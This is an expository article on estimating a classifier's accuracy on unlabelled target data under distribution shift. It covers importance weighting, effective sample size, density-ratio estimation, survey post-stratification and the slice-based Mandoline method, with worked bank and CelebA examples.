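# Estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels: reweighting, slices and the Mandoline method

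## Estimating accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly. Developers measure accuracy on examples whose correct labels they already have. The result holds for further examples of the same kind, but a model is often used on a different mix of examples, such as those from other customers or hospitals, or in other styles of writing. Its accuracy there may be much lower or higher, and measuring it directly would require labels for the new examples. Some statistical methods instead estimate the accuracy by combining the old labelled examples with the new unlabelled ones.

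In many applications, labels arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from business. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback. A subscription service recognises that a customer has left (churned) only after a period of inactivity, and a lender finds out about a default months after granting the loan. Engineers who cannot wait for labels monitor the input data for changes instead, but these changes correlate only weakly with drops in performance.

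Past decisions can also leave labels missing. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study these "selective labels" together with a change in the inputs. On a database of electronic health records, correcting for both problems tracked a model's true performance more closely than correcting for only one.

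*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic problem. We have a fixed model, labelled examples from one distribution (the source data) and unlabelled examples from another (the target data). We can count the model's correct answers on the source data, but we have to estimate its target accuracy, which is the probability that it correctly labels an example from the target distribution.

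One approach reweights the source data to resemble the target data. Others use the model's outputs on the target data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) lists methods that use confidence scores, agreement between predictions, or changes in the distribution of predictions, but still calls the task "highly challenging".

### How the two distributions can differ

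No method works for every possible change in the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but all the labels flip, so every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A model that was always right is now always wrong, yet nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled pictures alone. Any estimate of target accuracy therefore relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

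Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. An example is when an image classifier goes from a collection of mostly photographs to one with many cartoons. The labels still apply in the same way, since a cartoon of a cat counts as a cat.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. For example, more patients have the disease during an epidemic, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.

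Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

Support shift means that some target inputs have no counterpart in the source data. The textbook mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image, because the training set had no such pictures.

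These changes can occur together. For example, moving from only photographs to only cartoons, the textbook's example of covariate shift, is also a support shift.

### The importance-weighting identity

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift. Write pₛ(x) for the probability of an input x under the source distribution and pₜ(x) for its probability under the target distribution. The importance weight of x, or density ratio, is

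w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x).

An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source has a weight of 3. Let c equal 1 when the model labels an example correctly and 0 when it does not, and let a(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. The source expectation of weight times correctness is then

Eₛ(w · c) = Σ pₛ(x) · (pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)) · a(x) = Σ pₜ(x) · a(x) = Eₜ(c),

where the sum runs over all inputs. The last term is the target accuracy. The first contains labels from the source alone, so an analyst who has the weights can estimate it by averaging w · c over the labelled examples.

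The derivation needs two conditions. First, the distribution of labels given the inputs must be the same in the source and the target, because the last step uses a(x), the model's accuracy on input x in the source, as its accuracy on the same input in the target. Concept shift violates this condition. Second, the source must cover the target, because pₛ(x) cancels only if it is above zero wherever pₜ(x) is. Target inputs that never occur in the source drop out of the sum, and reweighting can't account for them. Source inputs that never occur in the target do less harm because, as Chen and colleagues note, they get a weight of zero, which only leaves fewer examples to average.

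The analyst seldom knows either probability and has to estimate their ratio from the two sets of inputs. This is hard when the inputs have many features. If the inputs are sorted into a few groups, the analyst can estimate the ratio for each group by counting how many inputs from each set fall into it.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a bank tests a fraud detector on 1,000 labelled card payments, 800 made in shops and 200 online. Some months later, most payments are online, and the bank does not yet know which of the new ones are fraudulent.

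| | Shop payments | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source examples | 800 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) |
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |

The source accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. With the weights, the correct answers add up to 760 × 0.5 + 140 × 3 = 800, so the estimated target accuracy is 80%. The model's accuracy on each kind of payment is the same as before, but the new data contains more of the kind on which it does badly.

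This calculation treats each group as a single input, so it assumes that the model's accuracy within each group is the same in the target as in the source. If fraudsters had changed their methods and the detector were now right on only 50% of online payments, the true target accuracy would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. The estimate would still be 80%, and nobody could detect the error from the group shares alone.

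### Self-normalised weights and the effective sample size

Over the whole source distribution the weights average exactly 1. In a finite sample they usually do not, and the plain average of w · c can even exceed 100%. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 100%, and it requires the weights only up to a constant factor. In the bank's case the weights happen to sum to 1,000, so both versions give 80%. However, the self-normalised version has some bias, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018), the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples. The random error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so the bias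 becomes negligible by comparison in large samples but may matter in small ones.

Unequal weights also cost precision. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. When all weights are equal it is n. For the bank, the squared weights sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, and the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. By this measure, 1,000 reweighted payments are worth about as much as 500 labelled payments from the target itself.

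*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) stresses that a few large weights can do much more damage. If only 20 of the bank's 1,000 source payments were online, each would have a weight of 30 and the effective sample size would fall to 55. One more wrong answer among those 20 would lower the estimate by 3 percentage points. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise from model training, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate more precise but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. With a power of one half, the bank's original sample has an effective size of 832 instead of 500, but the estimate is 85.5%, which is 5.5 points too high.

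The formula for the effective sample size is an approximation. In large samples the variance of the self-normalised estimate is about Eₛ(w²(c − A)²) / n, where A is the target accuracy. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula by treating the squared deviation (c − A)² as unrelated to the weights. The variance then becomes Eₛ(w²) · A(1 − A) / n. An ordinary sample of n_eff target examples has variance A(1 − A) / n_eff, and equating the two variances gives n_eff = n / Eₛ(w²), which the formula above estimates from the sample. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys, explains that survey statisticians make the same assumption under the name "haphazard weights".

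The assumption is often doubtful for accuracy estimates, because the weights may well be largest where the model does worst. This happens in the bank's case, where the full variance expression gives an effective sample size of about 390 instead of 500.

A more serious limitation is that the effective sample size can be high even when the source data lacks a whole group found in the target data. Suppose that all 1,000 source payments had come from shops. Each would have a weight of 0.4, the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, and the self-normalised estimate would be 95%, against a true target accuracy of 80%. The formula uses only the weights of the source examples, so the missing online payments do not affect it. Elvira and colleagues add that the effective sample size never falls below 1, even where the true variance is infinite. A low value is therefore good reason to distrust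 an estimate, but a high value is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Origins in survey sampling

Survey statisticians used such weights long before machine learning researchers did. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) considered samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator of a population total weights each sampled unit by one over its probability of selection, so a farm with a one-in-ten chance of being selected counts as ten farms.

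*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied weighting to the fitting of predictive models. It showed that the best weight in large samples is the density of the covariate in the population divided by its density in the observations, unless the model has the right form, in which case equal weights are best. That exception doesn't apply to measuring a finished model's accuracy, because the share of correct answers depends on the mix of inputs whenever the model does better on some inputs than on others. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* credits Sugiyama and colleagues (2007) with importance-weighted cross-validation, which extended weighting from fitting to evaluation.

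The bank's calculation most closely resembles post-stratification in polling. A pollster divides the respondents into groups, by age and education for instance, and weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. As *Creating Survey Weights in R Using Census Data* (2022) points out, this works only with characteristics that the survey has measured and whose distribution in the population the pollster knows. Similarly, for a classifier, someone must be able to sort both source and target examples into groups without seeing the target labels.

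Polling also offers evidence on how much bias such weighting can remove. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared weighted answers from more than 30,000 interviews with self-selected online respondents against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The average bias was 8.4 percentage points without weights, and no procedure brought it below 6. Adding political variables such as party affiliation to the demographic ones removed another 1.4 points, while more complex statistical methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples barely reduced the bias. With the simplest method and both sets of variables, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points but left the average bias at 6.3.

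So the choice of groups mattered more than the technique, and much bias remained even with the better choice. People who volunteer for online surveys may differ from others of the same age, education and party, and weights on those traits cannot correct for that. The bank's estimate fails in the same way when accuracy on online payments has changed. Adding another variable does not always change the estimates much. Since June 2025, Pew Research Center, which ran the 2018 study, has also weighted its surveys to the 2024 presidential vote. Its *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that 182 of 184 estimates from its main panel moved by a point or less, in surveys whose weights already accounted for party.

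No census supplies the groups for texts and images, so somebody has to define them. A slice is a group of examples that share a property, and a slicing function is a rule, possibly inaccurate, that decides whether an example belongs to it. The slides for Chen and colleagues' conference talk give an example in which a model judges the sentiment of short sentences. One slicing function checks for "not" or "n't" as a sign of negation, another for "he" or "him", and another for strong words such as "love" and "adore". In this example, the model's accuracy is 91% on the source data, and reweighting by these slices gives an estimate of 84% for the target.

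Chen and colleagues built Mandoline on this idea. It computes importance weights from each example's slice memberships instead of its full input, so there are far fewer dimensions to compare and the user can leave out properties irrelevant to accuracy. It also adjusts the weights for slicing functions that overlap or make mistakes, using what the user knows about their reliability.

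## Weighting by all the features, and how one irrelevant feature spoils it

The bank got its weights by counting, but counting fails for photographs or reviews, which software represents as hundreds or thousands of numbers called features. Hardly any two examples match on all of them, so an analyst who wants to weight by all the features has to fit a function ŵ(x) that estimates the weight of any input.

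Most methods estimate the ratio of the target density to the source density directly, because estimating each density separately and then dividing is error-prone. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which weights private agency samples for Japanese labour statistics, warns that the division often amplifies errors, particularly where the denominator is small. Suppose the true density at some input is 0.06 in the target and 0.02 in the source, so the weight is 3. Underestimating the source density by 0.01 doubles the weight to 6, while underestimating the target density by the same amount only lowers it to 2.5. Adding features makes the densities themselves harder to estimate. According to Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, the number of examples needed for the same quality grows exponentially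 with the number of features.

### Four ways to estimate the ratio

One method uses a classifier, separate from the model under evaluation. The analyst pools the source and target inputs and trains the classifier to tell which of the two sets an input came from. Let q(x) be its probability that x came from the target data, and let nₛ and nₜ be the numbers of source and target examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds q(x) / (1 − q(x)) estimate nₜpₜ(x) / nₛpₛ(x), so

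ŵ(x) = (nₛ / nₜ) · q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

If the bank has 1,000 source payments, 200 of them online, and 2,000 target payments, 1,200 of them online, the odds that an online payment came from the target are 1,200 to 200, or 6. Multiplying by 1,000 / 2,000 gives the weight of 3 found earlier. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which models the odds as exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Kernel mean matching looks for one weight per source example such that the weighted source data has the same averages as the target data. It transforms each input x into a long list of derived features φ(x) and solves

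minimise ‖ (1/nₛ) Σ wᵢφ(xᵢ) − (1/nₜ) Σ φ(xⱼ) ‖²,

where i runs over the source examples and j over the target examples. Every weight must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum, and the weights must average about 1. The transformation comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With the common Gaussian kernel, φ is so rich that all the averages agree only if the two distributions do.

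Least-squares fitting minimises the squared difference between ŵ and the true weight w over the source distribution. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square leaves it only in a constant and in the term Eₛ(ŵ · w), which equals Eₜ(ŵ). The objective is therefore

minimise ½ Eₛ(ŵ²) − Eₜ(ŵ),

and the analyst can estimate both terms by averaging over the two samples. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, build ŵ from Gaussian bumps centred on target examples. Their fast version, uLSIF, adds a penalty on large coefficients, solves a system of linear equations and sets any negative coefficients to zero. In their experiments it was about as accurate as the best existing method and took less computation.

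KLIEP, the method of Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, starts from the fact that the source density times the correct weight is the target density. It chooses ŵ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between pₜ and ŵ · pₛ. Only one term of this divergence depends on ŵ, which leaves

maximise Eₜ(log ŵ), subject to Eₛ(ŵ) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0.

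Without the condition on the average, increasing every weight would always improve the score. Logistic regression on the features gives the same weights as the log-linear form of KLIEP that Mandoline extends.

*Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) presents the four methods as special cases of a single procedure that fits an estimated ratio to the true one, with a different measure of misfit in each case. For the methods that use Gaussian kernels, choosing the kernel's width is difficult in practice. If it is too narrow, the estimated weights have sharp peaks around individual examples, and if it is too wide, they miss real differences. KLIEP and uLSIF can choose the width by cross-validation, which tests the fit on held-out examples. Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the source examples it was fitted to, so it can't directly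 use the same check.

Sugiyama and colleagues compared the methods on normal distributions with up to 20 features, using 100 source and 1,000 target examples. Only the mean of one feature differed between source and target. As they added features, the error from dividing two density estimates rose sharply. The direct methods did better when their kernel width was suitable, and KLIEP with cross-validation did best overall.

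Even 20 features can be too many for accurate weights. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) tests newer methods based on decision trees, including one that gives an interval for the logarithm of each ratio. In some 20-feature simulations, the intervals failed to contain the true value too often. They rarely had the wrong sign, so they usually showed whether an input was more common in the target or in the source, but estimating accuracy also requires knowing how much more common it was.

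### An example in which the exact weights fail

All these methods try to estimate the ratio pₜ(x) / pₛ(x), but sometimes even the exact ratio is useless. Chen and colleagues give an example with two independent features. The feature x₁ has a normal distribution whose mean and variance differ between the source and the target. The feature x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, and it has no effect on whether the model is right. It could be a time stamp, if all the target examples come from a different year.

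Every source example has a value of x₂ at which the target density is zero, so every weight is zero. The estimate is then

(1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ = (1/n) Σ 0 · cᵢ = 0,

however accurate the model is and however many labelled examples there are. Self-normalising doesn't help, because it would divide zero by zero. Weighting on x₁ alone gives

Eₛ( (pₜ(x₁) / pₛ(x₁)) · c ) = ∫ pₜ(x₁) · a(x₁) dx₁ = Eₜ(c),

where a(x₁) is the model's accuracy at x₁, which is the same in both distributions because x₂ has no effect on it. This is the correct target accuracy.

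However, we can't confirm from the data that x₂ is irrelevant. The labelled examples may show that accuracy doesn't vary with x₂ between 0 and 1, but none of them has x₂ between −1 and 0. If x₂ measured brightness and the model failed on dark pictures, weighting on x₁ alone would give a wrong but plausible estimate, which is harder to notice than an estimate of zero.

### Two synthetic tests

Chen and colleagues also ran two simulations in which the source and target overlap. Each example in both simulations has a property g₁, which is 0 for 25% of the source examples and 75% of the target examples. Each example also has a label of 0 or 1, whose probability depends on features related to g₁. The task was to estimate the average label in the target data, which is the same calculation as estimating accuracy, with the label in place of c. The researchers compared Mandoline with logistic regression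 on all the features. They divided each method's error by the difference between the source and target average labels, so a relative error of 1 is no better than using the source average unchanged.

One test, with 10,000 source and 10,000 target examples, added a spurious feature that was 1 for every target example but was 1 for a source example only with probability p. For small p, the relative error of the classifier's weights exceeded 1. Mandoline, which weighted on g₁ alone, had a relative error of 0.01.

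In this test the source covers the target, so an estimate using the exact weights would be right on average. But the weights are zero for every source example without the spurious feature. If p is 0.001, only about 10 of the 10,000 source examples have nonzero weights, which average 1,000. An average of ten labels has a standard error of around 16 percentage points. Weighting on g₁ alone gives weights of 3 and 1/3, and an effective sample size of about 4,300.

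The classifier may do better when no source example has the spurious feature than when a few do. Chen and colleagues note that logistic regression can still work well with completely disjoint supports if the analyst regularises it (penalises large coefficients) and self-normalises the weights. The fitted weights have the form exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), which helps to explain this. If x₂ is 0 for every source example, b₂ has no effect on their weights, which then differ only through x₁. The penalty also keeps b₂ from growing without limit, so the classifier still makes some use of x₁. These fitted weights are usable only because they differ from the exact ones, which are all zero. If a handful of source examples have x₂ = 1, the classifier multiplies their weights by exp(b₂), which is about 1,100 when b₂ is 7, and these examples dominate the estimate.

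The other test added noise features that had the same distribution in the source and the target, so the exact weights did not depend on them. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 source and 10,000 target examples, with an average label of about 0.59 in the source and 0.42 in the target. The classifier's weights worked well with few noise features. Once there were about as many noise features as source examples, the error rose rapidly, and eventually the estimate was no better than the unadjusted source average. Mandoline's relative error was about 0.06, or one percentage point, similar to the classifier's error without noise features.

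This happens because the classifier overfits. Among a thousand noise features, some combinations happen to distinguish these particular source examples from the target examples, and the classifier bases its weights on them. Chen and colleagues point out that in medical imaging the raw features can outnumber the examples by orders of magnitude.

The setup of both tests favours Mandoline, because it was given the relevant property while the classifier had to find it among the features. A stronger penalty might also have made the classifier less sensitive to the noise. The tests are therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the relevant property than for any particular way of fitting weights.

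### How the variance of the weights limits precision

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study what happens when the analyst knows the weights exactly and doesn't have to estimate them. They focus on training, where an algorithm chooses among many candidate models, but some of their results concern a single fixed model and apply directly to evaluation.

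Since the weights average 1, their variance is

Varₛ(w) = Eₛ(w²) − 1, where Eₛ(w²) = Σ pₜ(x)² / pₛ(x).

Eₛ(w²) is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Reweighting divides the effective sample size by Eₛ(w²), which is 2 for the bank.

If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plain weighted estimate from n examples is within

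M · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value. For the bank, M is 3 and n is 1,000, which gives a margin of 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 20 of the source payments were online, M would be 30 and the margin 129 points, which is useless. Cortes and colleagues derive a second bound that depends less on the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the estimated one by no more than

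2M ln(1/δ) / 3n + √( 2Eₛ(w²) ln(1/δ) / n ).

With 20 online payments, this comes to 39 points. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees and are much wider than the typical error. If the model is right on 14 of the 20 online payments and 95% of the others, the standard error of the self-normalised estimate is about 6 points.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the error does depend on Eₛ(w²). For example, if a model is always wrong, its weighted error rate is the average of the weights, which varies around the correct value of 1 with variance (Eₛ(w²) − 1) / n. Self-normalising would remove the error in this case, but in general a single large weight can dominate the sum of self-normalised weights too.

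For many pairs of distributions, the weights have no upper limit, but this need not be a problem. A blog post, *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The weight grows without limit as x increases, but a source example would have to lie about 14 standard deviations above the mean to get a weight of 2. Eₛ(w²) is only 1.0025, so reweighting loses almost no precision.

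Cortes and colleagues show that a finite Eₛ(w²) is enough for a guarantee even when the weights have no maximum. The guarantee covers a family of models at once, and its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) rather than the usual n^(−1/2). Halving the margin therefore takes more than six times as many examples, instead of four times. For a single fixed model, the central limit theorem gives the usual rate in large samples.

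### When the variance is infinite

The variance of the weights can be infinite even for simple distributions. Suppose that x has a normal distribution with mean 0 in both the source and the target, with variance σₛ² in the source and σₜ² in the target. Then

pₜ(x)² / pₛ(x) = σₛ / (σₜ²√(2π)) · exp(−kx²), where k = 1/σₜ² − 1/(2σₛ²).

Eₛ(w²) is the integral of this expression over all x. If k is positive, the curve falls towards zero on both sides and the integral is finite:

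Eₛ(w²) = σₛ² / ( σₜ · √(2σₛ² − σₜ²) ).

If k is zero the curve is flat, and if k is negative it rises on both sides, so the integral is infinite in both cases. Since k is positive only when σₜ² < 2σₛ², the weights have infinite variance once the target variance is at least twice the source variance. With a source variance of 1, Eₛ(w²) is 1.15 for a target variance of 1.5, 2.3 for 1.9 and 7.1 for 1.99.

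When the target is wider than the source, many target values lie far from the mean, where the source has very few examples, and those few get enormous weights. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10. The most extreme of n source examples then has a weight on the order of n^0.99, so a few examples outweigh all the rest. Cortes and colleagues also trained classifiers on two-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the limit of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, training succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

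Infinite variance does not bias the plain weighted estimate, which still approaches the true value as the sample grows. But the usual standard error no longer applies, and this may not be apparent from the sample. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that, when the target is wider than the source, the average of w^α is finite only for α below σₜ² / (σₜ² − σₛ²). A sample estimate of Eₛ(w²) has finite variance only if the average of w⁴ is finite, which requires σₜ² to be less than 4/3 of σₛ². Above that limit, the effective sample size can look adequate simply because the sample does not yet include an extreme example.

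For independent features, Eₛ(w²) is the product of the Eₛ(w²) values for the individual features. Each feature contributes a factor of 1 if it doesn't shift and more than 1 if it does, even if it has no effect on accuracy. If the target variance is 1.5 times the source variance for each feature, Eₛ(w²) is about 18 with 20 features and about 1.8 million with 100. By this measure, a million labelled source examples with 100 features would be worth less than one labelled target example.

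### Clipping the weights and dropping features

A common remedy is clipping, which lowers every weight above a threshold to that threshold. This limits the variance but introduces bias, because the most underrepresented inputs no longer get enough weight. In the bank's sample with only 20 online payments, clipping their weights from 30 to 10 and self-normalising raises the effective sample size from 55 to 166 and lowers the standard error from 6.3 to 3.7 percentage points. But online payments now make up a third of the weighted sample instead of 60%, so the estimate rises from 80% to 86.7%, and the added bias of 6.7 points outweighs the gain in precision.

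Cortes and colleagues found something similar in one of their training experiments. Clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. They got faster learning than with the exact weights by dividing the weights into quantiles and giving each example the average weight of its quantile. Reddi, Póczos and Smola, in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, propose another compromise for training, which starts from a biased estimate with low variance and then corrects it.

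Chen and colleagues object that clipping and self-normalising reduce the variance without removing its cause. In the test with the spurious feature, for instance, thousands of examples have an exact weight of zero, and clipping the ten or so large weights would not make those examples count towards the estimate.

Dropping features can remove the cause. Let z be a summary of the input x, such as a few of its features. The exact weight for z is the average of the full weights over the source examples with that value of z:

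pₜ(z) / pₛ(z) = Eₛ( w(x) | z ).

Averaging cannot increase the variance, so exact weights on a summary never vary more than exact weights on all the features. Weights on a summary are also easier to estimate. But, as with the bank's groups, they can bias the accuracy estimate if an omitted feature affects accuracy and its distribution shifts.

In *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction*, Stojanov, Gong and colleagues (2019) reduce the number of dimensions because ratios estimated from many features can have a large variance. Chen and colleagues note that such methods generally assume a linear subspace, meaning that the shift affects only a few weighted sums of the features. A method that kept the features on which the source and target differ most would choose x₂ in the two-feature example, since x₂ separates them perfectly. To choose x₁ instead, the analyst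 has to know something about what affects the model's accuracy.

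## Blurry photographs: reweighting by one known group

Mandoline relies on its user to supply this knowledge. Its simplest test uses a single group of photographs, which the user knows in advance.

The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. MMLab's home page for the collection, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each image, including "blurry". Chen and colleagues evaluated models that classify the faces as male or female. They selected the data so that 1% of the source photographs and 30% of the target photographs were labelled "blurry", and gave Mandoline this label as its only slice. They used the correct answers for the target only to check the estimates.

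### Four kinds of property

Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into four kinds, called g, h, a and b. All the examples in the table except blur are hypothetical.

| Kind | Does it shift? | Does it matter for accuracy? | Does the user supply it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blur |
| h | Yes | Yes | No | Poor lighting that the user overlooked |
| a | Yes | No | No need | The year in which someone uploaded the picture |
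| b | No | Perhaps | No need | Hats, if they are equally common in both sets |

The time stamp x₂ in the earlier two-feature example belongs to a, so weighting by g leaves it out. Mandoline's user therefore needs to list only the properties that both shift and matter. Any such property the user forgets falls into h and can bias the estimate.

The kind depends on the model as well as the data. A watermark in the corner of the target photographs belongs to *a* if the classifier ignores it, but to *g* or *h* if the classifier has learned to associate watermarks with men. A list of slices that works for one model may therefore be incomplete for another.

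### Why the slices can be enough

Assumption 1 in the paper lists three conditions for weighting by slices to work. The change must be a covariate shift. The properties in a must make no difference to the labels or the model's predictions once the other properties are known. The properties in b must have the same distribution in the source and the target among examples that agree on g and h. Under these conditions, if h is empty, meaning the user has missed nothing, weighting the source examples by pₜ(g) / pₛ(g) gives the target accuracy (Proposition 1).

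The proof follows the importance-weighting identity, with g in place of x and c again marking a correct answer:

Eₛ( (pₜ(g) / pₛ(g)) · c ) = Σ pₜ(g) · Eₛ(c | g),

where Eₛ(c | g) is the model's source accuracy on examples with slice memberships g. This equals the target accuracy if Eₛ(c | g) = Eₜ(c | g), and Assumption 1 guarantees that it does. Among examples with the same g, accuracy can vary only with b, since a is irrelevant and h is empty. The distribution of b is the same in both sets, so the average accuracy is the same too.

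The condition on b can fail even when other features are as common in the target as in the source. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in both sets show hats, and that the model is less accurate on those photographs. In the source, a tenth of the blurry photographs show hats. In the target, all the photographs with hats are blurry, and they make up a third of the blurry photographs. The model's accuracy on blurry photographs is therefore lower in the target, and weighting by blur alone no longer gives the right answer.

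The source must also cover every combination of slice memberships that occurs in the target, but the properties in a need no such overlap.

### The error that remains

The same algebra gives the exact error when Assumption 1 fails. Call all the examples with the same combination of slice memberships a cell. With one slice there are two cells, sharp and blurry. Let Sₖ and Tₖ be the shares of cell k in the source and the target, and let Aₖˢ and Aₖᵗ be the model's accuracy on that cell in each. With unlimited data, the slice-weighted estimate is Σ TₖAₖˢ and the true target accuracy is Σ TₖAₖᵗ, so

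true accuracy − estimate = Σ Tₖ · (Aₖᵗ − Aₖˢ).

The estimate's error is the change in accuracy within each cell, averaged with weights equal to each cell's share of the target. If accuracy changes by at most 2 points in every cell, the estimate is off by at most 2 points. A rise in one cell can offset a fall in another.

So in practice, accuracy within each cell has to be stable, as in the bank's example. Assumption 1 ensures this, but the estimate can be right without it. For example, some labels may change their meaning, as long as the model gains as many correct answers in each cell as it loses.

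Using the plain source accuracy as the estimate adds a second error:

true accuracy − source accuracy = Σ (Tₖ − Sₖ) · Aₖˢ + Σ Tₖ · (Aₖᵗ − Aₖˢ).

Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from the changed mix of cells, but not the second, which is the error from before. If the two sums have opposite signs, reweighting can make the estimate worse, because the first was cancelling some or all of the second.

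Social scientists divide differences between populations in the same way. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two averages into a part due to differences in the populations' characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics. The original version assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the characteristics. This assumption always holds when each cell has its own yes-or-no variable, and the decomposition then gives the formula above.

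*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar split to models that have already got worse, such as one trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. Some inputs may occur in only one of the two places, so accuracy on them cannot be compared directly. The method therefore uses a third distribution, made up of inputs that both places share. It compares the model's performance on the source inputs and the shared ones, then on the shared inputs in the two places, and finally on the shared inputs and the target ones. The middle step measures the effect of changed outcomes, and the other two measure the effect of changed inputs.

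This diagnosis needs labels from both places. An analyst without target labels can calculate the first sum in the formula, because it contains only cell shares and source accuracies. The second sum contains the target accuracies Aₖᵗ, so the analyst can't calculate it and has to argue from knowledge of the data that it is small.

### The numbers for sharp and blurry photographs

Suppose a model is right on 97.5% of the sharp photographs and 91% of the blurry ones, in the source and the target alike.

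| | Sharp | Blurry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 99% | 1% |
| Share of target | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 91% |
| Weight | 0.70 / 0.99 ≈ 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 |

The source accuracy is 0.99 × 97.5% + 0.01 × 91% ≈ 97.4%. The slice-weighted estimate is 0.70 × 97.5% + 0.30 × 91% ≈ 95.6%, which is also the true target accuracy. Without weights, the estimate would be 1.9 points too high.

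A blurry photograph counts about 42 times as much as a sharp one, which makes the estimate much less precise. The average squared weight is 0.99 × 0.71² + 0.01 × 30² ≈ 9.5, so the effective sample size is about a tenth of the source sample size.

Chen and colleagues tested two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are neural networks with 18 and 50 layers. The table gives the average estimation errors in percentage points.

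| Estimate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy without weights | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Classifier weights on the image features | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mandoline with the "blurry" slice | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The errors in the first row are close to the 1.9 points in the example. If they come entirely from the changed mix of sharp and blurry photographs, each error equals the 29-point rise in the share of blurry ones times the accuracy gap between the two groups. That gap would be about 6.8 points for ResNet-18 and 6.0 points for ResNet-50.

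The classifier weights removed 70 to 76% of the error, and Mandoline removed over 90%. The classifier had no explicit information about blur, but blur affects the whole picture, so the features probably reflect it strongly enough for the classifier to detect it.

### How much of the accuracy was luck

The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few photographs. In a source sample of 10,000, only 100 would be blurry, and they would carry 30% of the total weight. If the model got one more of them wrong, the estimate would fall by 0.3 points, about twice Mandoline's average error in the experiment.

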